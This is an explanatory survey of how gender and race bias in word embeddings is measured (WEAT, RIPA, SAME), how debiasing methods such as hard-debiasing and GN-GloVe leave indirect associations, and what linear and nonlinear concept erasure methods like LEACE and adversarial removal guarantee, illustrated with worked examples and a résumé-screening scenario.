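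Nearly neutral professions change labels most easily, and those changes matter least. But the sizes of the scores were also unstable. On average, 69 per cent of switches from one pair to another moved a profession's score by at least one standard deviation.

Longer lists reduce this kind of error. If the directions have equal lengths and an average cosine of 0.5 with each other, the average directions from two separate sets of eight pairs have a cosine of 8 × 0.5/(1 + 7 × 0.5) = 0.89, or an angle of about 27 degrees. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2022) reports similar stability in practice, using a measure that averages the vectors in each list before taking cosines. When the lists for each social group were cut to three words, the results had a rank correlation with the originals of 0.92 for word2vec and 0.88 for GloVe.

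Averaging removes only the errors that vary from word to word. If most of a list consists of family terms such as "mother" and "daughter", adding "sister" and "aunt" will not make it represent women at work any better. Choosing shorter lists at random from one long list, as Bommasani and Liang did, cannot reveal a fault shared by the whole list. The lists in *Bad Seeds* had several words each and still gave different results.

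One remedy is to treat a word list as a sample of the words a researcher could reasonably have chosen. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, did this for direct bias, an older score that averages how closely neutral words align with a gender direction, ignoring the sign. They repeatedly resampled the lists and recalculated the score for vectors trained on different Reddit forums. The politics forum scored higher than the pictures forum, but the difference was well within the variation between samples (p > 0.5). The programming forum remained more biased than the politics forum (p < 0.001). Anyone comparing two sets of vectors with WEAT could run the same check.

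### Retraining the vectors

Brunet and colleagues found that retraining on the same text can change the score. Du and colleagues trained both skip-gram and GloVe vectors 32 times on each of three bodies of text and measured gender associations with 23 word pairs. Most words had acceptable test-retest reliability, with an intraclass correlation above 0.6 on a scale where 1 means retraining changes nothing. Rare words were less reliable. In the skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, 0.1 per cent of the full vocabulary had a correlation below 0.5, compared with 0.01 per cent of 10,000 common words.

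Du and colleagues also found that the 23 gender pairs were mostly consistent with one another. This can be reconciled with Zhang and colleagues' result because Du and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha, which measures how steady an average is. Alpha rises with the number of items, and if the pairs' scores vary equally, 23 pairs reach the customary threshold of 0.7 with an average correlation between pairs of only 0.09. Individual pairs can therefore disagree a great deal while their average remains fairly stable. Consistency also depended on the text. WEAT's mathematics words gave consistent scores in a science forum but often not in a history forum.

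Changing the training method can affect the score more than retraining does. In *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings*, Rai and Awekar (2024) trained word2vec and fastText (which builds a word's vector partly from its letter sequences) on English Wikipedia, using seven vector sizes from 20 to 1,000 numbers. When the test compared male and female names with career and family words, word2vec's score averaged 1.85 across the sizes, with a standard deviation of only 0.04. When it compared mathematics and arts words with gendered words, the score averaged 1.40, with a standard deviation of 0.49.

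With fastText, the averages for the same two tests were −0.49 and −0.19. A company that switched from word2vec to fastText could report that the career stereotype had reversed, without changing the training text. GloVe and word2vec agreed closely on gender in the original WEAT study, but that agreement evidently does not extend to every method.

### Grammatical gender in translated lists

Spanish nouns are masculine or feminine, and nouns with the same grammatical gender tend to have closer vectors. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) found in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* that this distorted an existing Spanish translation of WEAT. Nearly all the nouns in its science and arts lists were feminine, including *ciencia* (science), *geometría* (geometry), *escultura* (sculpture) and *novela* (novel). *Geometría* can be close to feminine words because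 of its grammatical gender, even if writers associate geometry with men.

Suppose grammatical gender moves each feminine noun's score by 0.05 towards the female words and each masculine noun's by 0.05 towards the male words. If every noun in both lists were feminine, the shifts would cancel when WEAT subtracts one list's average score from the other's. But if seven of the eight science nouns and five of the eight arts nouns were feminine, the science average would move 0.0375 towards the female words and the arts average only 0.0125. This 0.025 difference would hide part of any real association between science and men.

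Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced many of the nouns in the Spanish lists with adjectives that have masculine and feminine forms, such as *científico* and *científica* (scientific), so that the shifts caused by grammatical gender cancel within each list. But if both forms enter the test as separate words, they also widen the spread of scores, which lowers the effect size d. This makes a Spanish d from balanced lists hard to compare with an English one.

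Literal translation also kept the name "Amy" in the lists, although it is uncommon in Spanish-speaking communities and sounds upper-class there. It turned "firearms" into *arma de fuego*, which has no single vector because it is three words.

### RIPA

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed replacing WEAT with the relational inner product association (RIPA). For a word w and a pair of words x and y, it is

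RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / |x − y|

where |x − y| is the length of the difference vector. The score is the dot product of w with a direction of length 1 that runs from y to x. With several pairs, the direction is the first principal component of their differences, which is the single direction that captures the most variation among them.

RIPA removes the frequency fault. When "engineer" has a dot product of 1 with both "he" and "she", the numerator is 1 − 1 = 0, regardless of the two vectors' lengths. In ideal skip-gram vectors, the score is proportional to log [P(w | x)/P(w | y)], the same ratio that separated "she" from "he" in the toy corpus. RIPA has no p-value. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that whether an association arose by chance depends on how often the words occur together in the text, which the vectors alone do not record. They object to WEAT's significance test for the same reason.

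Because of this link to word counts, RIPA can be calculated from both the corpus and the vectors. Comparing the two results showed that skip-gram amplifies stereotypes. The increase was even larger for 164 words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen" and "dad", whose average association rose from 0.231 in the corpus to 0.522 in the vectors.

The comparison relies on two constants the researchers estimated. For a given pair, wrong values would rescale every word's corpus score by the same factor. This could change the apparent amount of amplification but would not explain why stereotyped words gained so much more than neutral ones.

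Ethayarajh and colleagues also claimed that RIPA hardly depends on the choice of word pair, so replacing "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen" would have a negligible effect. This assumes that the two pairs have roughly the same difference vector. When Zhang and colleagues tried this replacement, 91 of the 320 professions (28 per cent) switched between male and female. Across all ten pairs, RIPA's agreement was 0.42, slightly below the 0.45 for WEAT's word score. When the two formulas used the same pair, their agreement with each other was 0.83, so the choice of words mattered more than the choice of formula.

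RIPA also matched employment figures less closely than WEAT did. Bommasani and Liang compared several measures with the gender balance of 104 professions in US labour statistics. With figures from the 2010 census, the rank correlation was 0.505 for WEAT and 0.065 for RIPA. For average bias by decade over the twentieth century, it was 0.709 for WEAT and 0.261 for RIPA, although that comparison had only about ten data points. Bommasani and Liang attribute the difference to the use of principal components, since the measures that average vectors or scores did better.

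Schröder and colleagues give the plausible reason that the first principal component can capture differences within each group of words when these are larger than the difference between the groups. RIPA may therefore work better with one well-chosen pair, but it then depends entirely on that pair.

### SAME

Schröder and colleagues kept the cosine but dropped the division by the standard deviation. Their score is called SAME, for Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings. After scaling all the attribute vectors to length 1, it divides each word's WEAT score by the distance between the average vector of A, written ā, and the average vector of B, written b̄:

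b(w) = s(w, A, B) / |ā − b̄|

This equals the cosine between w and the direction ā − b̄. SAME averages the absolute values of these scores over all the target words, so it doesn't require dividing the words into X and Y.

If the distance is 0.8 in the worked example, the four words score 0.15, 0.10, −0.075 and −0.125, and SAME is 0.11. Dividing all the association scores by 100 lowers SAME to 0.0011. Raising the association score for "engineer" to 0.50 increases SAME to 0.23, whereas the same change lowered d. SAME is zero only if every word is exactly neutral, so grouping the words poorly cannot hide a bias.

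SAME is better than d for these purposes, but it ranks the words within one set of vectors in the same order as WEAT, because it divides all their WEAT scores by the same number. Schröder and colleagues tested it by training BERT on sentences in which they controlled how often each of 258 occupations appeared with a male pronoun. The scores from SAME and WEAT matched these frequencies equally well, with an average R² of about 0.4. SAME was only somewhat more consistent between models trained on the same gender proportions. The spread of its word scores differed by 12 per cent on average between these models, compared with 15 per cent for WEAT.

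The number of dimensions in the vectors is likely to be a bigger problem. Two random vectors have an average absolute cosine of about 0.11 in 50 dimensions and 0.05 in 300. Mirzaev and colleagues found that direct bias shrinks in the same way as dimensions are added, and warn against concluding that vectors with more dimensions are less biased. With two groups, SAME differs from direct bias mainly in how it finds the gender direction, so it should shrink too, though neither paper tests this. Uniform shrinkage doesn't affect WEAT's d, which doesn't depend on scale. Scores that do measure the strength of an association will also change with the number of dimensions, for reasons unrelated to gender.

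### Detecting an association and grading a model

In WEAT's defense, its creators designed it to detect associations, not to grade models. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues describe how researchers later used this indicator to predict bias, and count 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its sentence version. They advise against using it to measure bias in models but still consider it a good descriptive tool for human texts. Schröder and colleagues also find it useful for proving that a bias is present.

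This defence works well for the original study. Its lists were mostly long enough to keep d from being automatically extreme, and the researchers had not picked the words themselves. Frequency differences might have inflated some of the race results, but they are unlikely to explain why all ten GloVe tests showed effects of the expected sign. Antoniak and Mimno point out, though, that researchers who borrow a list from psychology still have to check it.

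The defence does not cover comparisons of effect size. Suppose the company with the résumé screener adopts new embeddings and reports that the effect size d for careers and gender has fallen from 1.2 to 0.4. The stereotype may have weakened, but d may also have fallen because the scores within one list spread out or because the new vectors were trained by a different method. To help distinguish these explanations, an auditor could ask for every word's score as well as d, and repeat the test with other published lists and with retrained vectors. If time is short, the other lists should come first, since Du and colleagues found that retraining usually makes little difference.

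These problems also affect descriptive research. The imaginary scholar in *Bad Seeds* was studying human texts, the use Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues recommend for WEAT. But the scholar asked which genre portrays women more negatively, which requires comparing magnitudes, and the answer changed with the word list.

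## What remains after a gender direction is removed from word vectors

An employer whose word vectors associate "nurse" with women may try to correct the vectors. Most corrections target direct association, a word's closeness to explicitly gendered words such as "she" and "woman". A word can also be associated with gender indirectly, by being close to other stereotyped words, as "nurse" is to "receptionist". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) drew this distinction in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, calling the two kinds "direct bias" and "indirect bias".

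Removing a word's closeness to "she" can leave an indirect association with gender through its closeness to other stereotyped words. This association can act as a proxy for gender, just as the remaining columns of a dataset can after the sex field is deleted. An anonymised résumé, for example, may still contain "receptionist" or "caregiver". Suppose recruiters rejected many applicants whose résumés mentioned "receptionist". If the two words have similar vectors, a screener trained on those decisions will probably also mark down résumés that mention "caregiver", even if that word hardly appeared in the training data.

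### Hard-debiasing

Bolukbasi and colleagues worked mainly with word2vec vectors trained on Google News, which they scaled to length 1. Their method, hard-debiasing, has three steps:

1. Find the gender direction. Take ten pairs such as "she" and "he", and subtract one vector from the other in each pair. The gender direction g is the first principal component of these differences.
2. Neutralise. From every gender-neutral word w, subtract its component along g, which is (w · g)g, and scale the result back to length 1.
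3. Equalise. Move the two words in a pair such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only along g and lie equally far from zero on opposite sides.

Suppose vectors have three numbers and g is (1, 0, 0), with positive values female. "Babysit" is (0.28, 0.96, 0), and neutralising it gives (0, 1, 0). If "grandmother" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "grandfather" is (−0.6, 0, 0.8), "babysit" still has a cosine of 0.8 with the first and 0 with the second, because the two words also differ in their second and third numbers. Equalising replaces those numbers with their averages and adjusts the first number to keep each vector's length at 1, which gives (0.82, 0.4, 0.4) and (−0.82, 0.4, 0.4). "Babysit" now has a cosine of 0.4 with both. Hard-debiasing ensures that every neutralised word has the same cosine with both words in any equalised pair.

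Someone has to decide which words are neutral and should lose the gender direction, since "grandmother" should stay female. Bolukbasi and colleagues listed 218 gender-specific words and used a linear classifier to extend the list to 6,449, out of 3 million words and phrases. Crowd workers judged 150 analogies to "she" and "he" that the vectors produced. After the direction was removed, the share that most workers considered stereotyped fell from 19 to 6 per cent, and the vectors did about as well as before on standard tests of word similarity and analogy.

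Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the extended word list, which included "wolf cub" and left out "godfather", was a weak point. In their test, hard-debiasing with this list preserved 80 per cent of the strongly gendered stereotyped analogies but only 16.5 per cent of the appropriate ones, such as "king" and "queen". The same projection with a different rule for choosing the words preserved 36.7 per cent of the stereotyped analogies and 94.9 per cent of the appropriate ones.

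### Gender-neutral GloVe

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues tried to separate gender from other information during training (*Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, 2018). Their method, gender-neutral GloVe (GN-GloVe), reserves the last number in each vector for gender. Training minimises GloVe's usual error plus two penalties. One pushes apart the reserved numbers of words such as "waiter" and "waitress". The other pushes the rest of each neutral word's vector towards being perpendicular to the gender direction. A developer can then drop the reserved number.

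Zhao and colleagues tried both methods in a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. With ordinary GloVe vectors, the system scored 30.2 points higher when the right answer matched a stereotype, as when "he" refers to a chief executive, than when it contradicted one. Both methods nearly halved this gap, to 15.7 points with hard-debiased GloVe and 16.1 with GN-GloVe without the number it reserves for gender. But the task depends heavily on direct association because it consists of matching pronouns to occupations. A screener that reads résumés without pronouns has to rely more on indirect association.

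### The debiasing theorem

Ethayarajh and colleagues gave the projection a theoretical basis. Skip-gram and GloVe implicitly fit a table M of co-occurrence statistics. The entry M(w, c) is the dot product of word w's vector and word c's neighbour vector. A word w is unbiased with respect to a set S of word pairs if M(w, x) = M(w, y) for every pair (x, y) in S. For example, "nurse" is unbiased with respect to "she" and "he" if its entries for the two words are equal.

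According to the theorem, if one subtracts from the vector of every word outside S its projection onto the space spanned by the difference vectors x − y, the table rebuilt from the new vectors is unbiased with respect to S. In this sense, subtracting the projection is equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus.

The proof takes two steps. First, projection puts w at a right angle to every difference vector, so w · (x − y) = 0. Second, under the theorem's assumptions, every word's neighbour vector is the same multiple λ of its word vector. Therefore

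M(w, x) − M(w, y) = λ w · (x − y) = 0

The theorem requires vectors that reproduce the table exactly, which real ones don't. It also requires removing the whole space spanned by the differences, from vectors that haven't been rescaled. Hard-debiasing instead removes a single principal component from vectors already scaled to length 1. How much that component misses depends on the vectors. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) reports that it accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation among the pairs in the original study and just over 40 per cent in the paper's own vectors.

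Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the word pairs in S. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of debiasing with only "man" and "woman". A word could still be closer to "policewoman" than to "policeman", because the difference between those two vectors may point in a different direction from the one removed.

### Stereotyped words stay together

Bolukbasi and colleagues offered only qualitative evidence that their method reduces indirect association. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured the association that remained. They excluded words that are gendered by definition and scored each of the others by projecting its original vector onto the difference between the original vectors for "he" and "she". They then looked for traces of these scores in the hard-debiased vectors and in GN-GloVe.

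The first test used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two clusters without using the scores. The second trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and tested it on the other 4,000. The third correlated a word's original score with the number of male-stereotyped words among its nearest neighbours.

| Test | word2vec, original | Hard-debiased | GloVe, original | GN-GloVe |
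|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in the first two rows. The clustering result is the stronger evidence against hard-debiasing. K-means assigns each word to the nearer of two centres, so the boundary between its clusters is flat, and a linear predictor could use the same boundary. Hard-debiasing therefore falls well short of linear guardedness, the property that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess. Later methods such as LEACE aim to provide this property.

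Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three of WEAT's gender tests, using male and female first names in place of words such as "he" and "girl", which the two methods handle well. All three associations remained significant in both sets of vectors. After hard-debiasing, the p-values were 0 for career and family, 0.00016 for mathematics and arts, and 0.047 for science and arts. For GN-GloVe, they were 0.00008, 0.0003 and 0.006, respectively. These p-values don't measure how much the associations weakened.

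Some of the 92.5 per cent clustering figure reflects the words' ordinary meanings rather than prejudice. The most female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which would probably end up near each other in any realistic text. George, Chew and Needell (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, point out that nobody knows how scattered stereotyped words ought to be, since a word's ordinary meaning often helps to predict its stereotype. Similarly, Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "mathematician" and "geometry" both have a male association but are also close because their meanings are related. The distinction makes little difference for the résumé screener, since a classifier trained on biased decisions can exploit either kind of similarity.

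Removing the gender direction can make the remaining gender information easier to use. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) describes an experiment by Prost and colleagues in which soft-debiasing, a gentler version of the method, made a classifier more biased. It attributes the increase in bias to the removal of noise from neutral words, which made clues about gender easier to detect.

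### How the theorem and the experiments fit together

The theorem and the experiments concern different entries in the co-occurrence table. Projection makes the entry for "nurse" with "she" equal to the entry for "nurse" with "he". It removes only the gender direction's contribution to the entry for "nurse" with "receptionist".

That part is usually small. Suppose two words of length 1 have a cosine of c with each other, and components a and b along g. After neutralising, their cosine is

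(c − ab) / √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

If "nurse" and "receptionist" both have a gender component of 0.3 and their cosine is 0.50, neutralising lowers it only to 0.41/0.91 = 0.45. A component of 0.3 is high for an occupation, since the average size across 327 occupations in the Google News vectors was 0.08. Neutralising two words with components of that size changes their dot product by only 0.0064, so most words keep nearly the same neighbours.

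The formula also explains why Bolukbasi and colleagues got encouraging results. They examined which occupations were closer to "softball" than to "football", and calculated that the gender direction accounted for 67 per cent of the similarity between "softball" and "receptionist". After hard-debiasing, "receptionist" dropped down the list and "infielder" moved up. If two words each had a gender component of 0.3 and their cosine was only 0.12, projection would lower the cosine to 0.03, because the words have little else in common. Projection removes most of the similarity between such pairs, but barely changes it for stereotyped words that also share a topic.

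Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the clusters may remain because hard-debiasing uses only a few word pairs. The small number of pairs is probably part of the reason, but adding more would not be enough, since the theorem constrains only the entries for words in S. Hall Maudslay and colleagues added 5,000 first names to the equalising step. In word vectors trained on Wikipedia, this lowered the effect sizes in three WEAT gender tests, which had been between 1.51 and 1.88, to −0.46, −0.42 and 0.85. However, they report that only a different approach, which changes the names in the training text, reduced indirect association.

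Removing more directions doesn't solve the problem either. Hard-debiasing assumes that a few directions can represent gender bias, which *Exploring the Linear Subspace* (2020) calls the linear subspace hypothesis. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) tested how far this holds by removing more and more principal components from GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors. Removing the first component brought direct association close to zero, but WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose again. Removing each additional component moved the vectors further from their original positions and tended to change more of their nearest neighbours.

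### Methods aimed at indirect association

*Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that moves each word away from neighbours whose similarity to it depends on the gender direction, while keeping the word near its original position. The paper scores vectors by roughly the share of a word's neighbours that are of this kind. At the paper's strictest threshold, GloVe scored 0.115, compared with 0.069 after hard-debiasing and 0.040 after the paper's method. GN-GloVe scored 0.142, worse than the original GloVe. But the score counts a neighbour only if the gender direction contributed to the similarity, so it misses associations that run entirely through other dimensions.

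James and Alvarez-Melis (2019), in *Probabilistic Bias Mitigation in Word Embeddings*, instead adjust the vectors until a word is about equally probable given its nearest male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped words. In the original vectors, the average share of male words among a word's stereotyped neighbours differed from one half by 0.323. Projection left this difference at 0.328, and their combined method reduced it to 0.034. However, the method trains on almost the same quantity that the score measures, and they applied it to a chosen list of words about professions, careers, arts and science, while a résumé contains many other words.

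Hall Maudslay and colleagues swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she" in a randomly chosen half of the training documents, then trained new vectors. This did not reduce indirect association, so they also swapped first names, matching 2,500 male names with 2,500 female ones of similar frequency and gender-specificity. Adding the name swaps cut the purity of the gender clusters by 49 per cent on average, and they call the method a partial solution. A company that uses ready-made vectors cannot apply it without retraining them.

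George and colleagues correct the co-occurrence counts before training. Suppose writers call male engineers handsome three times as often as female ones, and "engineer" refers to a man twice as often as to a woman. If p is the rate for women, the overall rate is (2/3)(3p) + (1/3)p = 7p/3. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall rate would be 2p, so the method multiplies the count for "handsome" with "engineer" by 6/7. In real text, the method uses the surrounding words to estimate whether each passage is about a man or a woman.

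The evaluation of the method used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) with stereotyped adjectives, such as "tough" and "sentimental", in place of explicitly gendered words. The table gives the median effect size, d, over ten training runs.

| Words compared with the adjectives | Original GloVe | Swapped text | Corrected counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female professions | 1.14 | 1.03 | 0.81 |
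| Mathematics and arts | 1.31 | 1.38 | 1.14 |
| Science and arts | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.15 |

In every row, the correction did better than swapping, but most of the association remained, and the ranges over the ten training runs overlapped. George and colleagues call the results "modest but suggestive".

Their test with invented words is more informative, because ordinary meaning cannot explain what remains. They added 32,000 sentences in which made-up nouns and adjectives had nothing in common except how often they appeared with "he" or "she". A perfect correction would have removed the association between the nouns and the adjectives, but the median d fell only from 2.00 to 1.41. Because d has no fixed scale, this drop may understate how much the association weakened, but the method clearly left some of it in place.

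Contextual embeddings have the same problem. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats a version of Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test with the 50 most male-stereotyped and 50 most female-stereotyped professions. Most existing debiasing methods did no better than the original embeddings, and the paper's own new methods also failed to separate gender from profession. Masking stereotypically male and female names worked slightly better than removing gendered words, which fits Hall Maudslay and colleagues' finding that names carry much of the indirect association.

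## What erasing a concept from embeddings guarantees

After hard-debiasing removed one gender direction, Gonen and Goldberg could still separate stereotypically male words from stereotypically female ones with a linear boundary. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in 2020, addresses this by repeating the removal. It trains a linear classifier to predict the group from the embeddings, removes the direction that classifier uses to separate the groups, and trains another classifier on what remains. It stops when a new classifier predicts the group no better than chance.

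Each round also deletes any other information along the removed direction. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) tried to erase parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT's embeddings with INLP. After twenty rounds had removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, a classifier could still identify parts of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. Their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removed 17 dimensions in a single step.

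### Equal means and linear guardedness

LEACE rests on a theorem that the following conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of the group has a lower loss than the best constant guess, which is linear guardedness.
- All groups have the same mean embedding.
- Every number in the embedding has zero covariance with group membership.
- Every linear classifier satisfies statistical parity.

A loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and the theorem covers all convex losses, including squared error and the logistic loss that most linear classifiers use in training. By Jensen's inequality, if several predictions have the same right answer, replacing them with their average never raises the average penalty under a convex loss. Suppose a probe gives two women probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 of being women. The squared errors are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. Giving both women 0.5 would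 lower the average to 0.25.

If women and men have the same mean embedding, no linear predictor of gender can beat the best constant guess. A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output for the group's mean embedding, so its average output is the same for women and men. Replacing each person's prediction with that average gives a constant guess, and by Jensen's inequality, the loss of this guess is no higher than the original predictor's. If the means differ, a classifier can achieve a lower logistic loss than the best constant guess by putting a small weight on the difference.

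The parity in the last condition applies only to average scores, so linear guardedness does not guarantee equal selection rates when an employer makes yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a screener gives every woman a score of 0, half the men a score of 1 and the other half −1. Both groups average 0, but a cutoff of 0.5 selects half the men and none of the women.

### Whitening, projecting and unwhitening

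Many transformations make the group means equal. LEACE is the one that changes the embeddings least, as measured by the average squared distance they move. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − x̄)

where x̄ is the mean of all the embeddings. The matrix W whitens them, meaning that it rescales them so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. P picks out the part that varies with the group, and W⁺ reverses the whitening.

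Suppose each embedding consists of two uncorrelated numbers with means of zero and variances of 4 and 1, and the women's mean embedding minus the men's is (2, 1). Whitening halves the first number, so the difference becomes (1, 1). The embedding (2, 0) becomes (1, 0), and its part along (1, 1) is (0.5, 0.5). Removing that part leaves (0.5, −0.5), and unwhitening doubles the first number to give (1, −0.5). The same steps reduce the difference between the group means to zero.

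Subtracting the component along (2, 1) without whitening would also make the means equal, but it would turn (2, 0) into (0.4, −0.8). The mean squared change across all the embeddings is 2.5 with LEACE and 3.4 with plain subtraction.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues had collected, using BERT embeddings and a linear classifier of professions. Erasing gender lowered accuracy only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent, and the typical gap between men's and women's true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the classifier on the edited embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158. That figure is more relevant to employers, who would normally retrain a screener after changing its embeddings.

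### Four points that a linear predictor cannot separate

Suppose group 0 consists of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and group 1 of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so the points already satisfy linear guardedness and LEACE would leave them unchanged. But the product of the coordinates is 1 in group 0 and −1 in group 1, so a small neural network can learn to tell the groups apart by checking whether the two coordinates have the same sign.

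A linear rule can still do better than guessing here when scored by accuracy. Assigning a point to group 0 when its coordinates add up to more than 1 gets three of the four points right. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Ordinary training with a convex loss would set both weights to zero, so it would not produce this rule.

After LEACE is applied to real embeddings, a nonlinear attacker can still identify the hidden attribute much better than a linear one can. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 face photographs with yes-or-no labels for attributes such as smiling. They chose 85 pairs of attributes, with one as the task and the other as the attribute to hide, and applied LEACE to embeddings from four image models. On new photographs, a linear attacker identified the hidden attribute with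 an average AUC of 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the model. This was slightly above the chance level of 0.5 because the guarantee holds exactly only on the data used to fit LEACE. A neural network reached an average AUC of 0.863 to 0.903.

### What adversarial removal promised

Before LEACE, many researchers hoped to remove nonlinear information about a protected attribute through adversarial training. An encoder turns each text into an embedding, a classifier uses the embedding for the task, and an adversary tries to predict the attribute from it. Training improves the adversary while changing the encoder to make the adversary fail. The adversary can be a neural network, which can detect nonlinear patterns, so researchers don't need to know in advance where the information lies. Once the adversary does no better than guessing, the embedding should contain no information about the attribute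 that the adversary could use.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, checked this on tweets. Their models predicted either a tweet's sentiment, using emojis as labels, or whether it mentioned another user. An automatic method based on dialect and location supplied the race labels. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same design as the adversary, on the same tweets. The table gives the attacker's accuracy, where chance is 50 per cent.

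| Task and protected attribute | No adversary | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's accuracy had fallen to about 50 per cent in every case, but this showed only that the encoder had learned to fool that particular adversary. For sentiment and race, the attacker did better still on tweets not used in the adversarial training, with an accuracy of 59.7 per cent.

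Using a larger adversary, giving its loss more weight or using several adversaries at once helped in some cases but not in others. Five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy for sentiment and race to 54.8 per cent, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the task. Elazar and Goldberg also made the data more like typical hiring records, so that one racial group wrote 80 per cent of the tweets with one sentiment and 20 per cent of those with the other. The attacker then reached 60.6 per cent accuracy despite the adversary.

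Rare words may explain part of the leakage. The tweets whose race label attackers consistently got right contained rarer words than the others, and the encoder may have seen these words too seldom to learn to remove the racial information they carried. Most of the leakage, though, came from the part of the network that combines words in order. Adversarial training reduced leakage in all four cases, but only a newly trained attacker can measure what remains.

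### Nonlinear erasure since 2025

Another approach is to compute a fixed set of nonlinear features and linearly erase the group from them. This would work for the four points above if one of the features were the product of the coordinates. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that these kernel methods protect only against predictors that are linear in the chosen features. A predictor that is nonlinear in those features can still recover the group.

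The erasure method Obliviator reduces a measure of dependence called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC measures how strongly smooth functions of the embedding vary with smooth functions of the protected attribute. With suitable kernels, it is zero only if the embedding and the attribute are statistically independent. In tests on biographies and tweets, nonlinear attackers predicted the attribute 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier methods were applied, but only close to chance after Obliviator. This is an experimental result, since a program can only estimate HSIC from a sample. The trade-off between erasure and accuracy worsened when the sample linked race more strongly to sentiment.

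Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduce the same measure but preserve the remaining information differently. They train a decoder to rebuild the original embedding from the erased one plus the person's gender. If the decoder succeeds, the erased embedding must contain everything in the original except gender. On BERT embeddings of the biographies, attackers predicted gender after erasure with about 56 per cent accuracy, which is roughly chance, while professions could still be predicted with 74 per cent accuracy. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator's profession accuracy was 61 per cent when it could use the profession labels and 56 per cent when it could not.

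Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction and independence from gender are together enough for perfect nonlinear guardedness. The theorem assumes this independence, which is the protection itself, and their training procedure doesn't guarantee it. The theorem adds that no other information is lost. It also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of gender, which isn't true of biographies, because professions differ in their share of women. In their simulation, small departures from this assumption did little harm. They warn that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee" and that incomplete erasure can give a false sense of protection.

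Perfect erasure can be guaranteed if one knows enough about the data. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives the most information an embedding can keep under perfect erasure and gives a function that achieves such erasure. The embeddings must take a finite number of values, and one must know their distribution, which may be hard to estimate from a small sample. This is consistent with a conjecture by Belrose and colleagues that no practical method can stop every nonlinear predictor without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an embedding could contain the group in encrypted form.

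### Erasing the group overall and within each label

All these methods try to hide the group across the whole population. Even if they succeed, the embedding can still contain information about the group among people with the same task label, which is called conditional leakage. He et al. prove that when the group and the label are associated, an erased embedding cannot be linearly guarded both overall and within each label unless it loses its linear information about the task.

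The proof takes only a few lines. Let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of men and women whom recruiters invited to an interview. Suppose erasure holds within each label, so that invited men and invited women have the same mean embedding m₁, and rejected men and women have the same mean m₀. The men's overall mean is then m₀ + π₁(m₁ − m₀), the women's is m₀ + π₀(m₁ − m₀), and the difference is

(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀)

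Overall guardedness requires this to be zero. If recruiters invited men and women at different rates, m₁ must equal m₀, so a linear screener can no longer learn to tell invited applicants from rejected ones.

Suppose recruiters invited 80 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women, and a linear score averages 10 for invited applicants and 2 for rejected ones, regardless of sex. Men then average 8.4 overall and women 4.4. Overall erasure has to close this gap of 4 points, for example by lowering every man's score by 4. Invited men would then average 6 and invited women 10, so anyone who knows that an applicant was invited can use the score to guess the applicant's sex.

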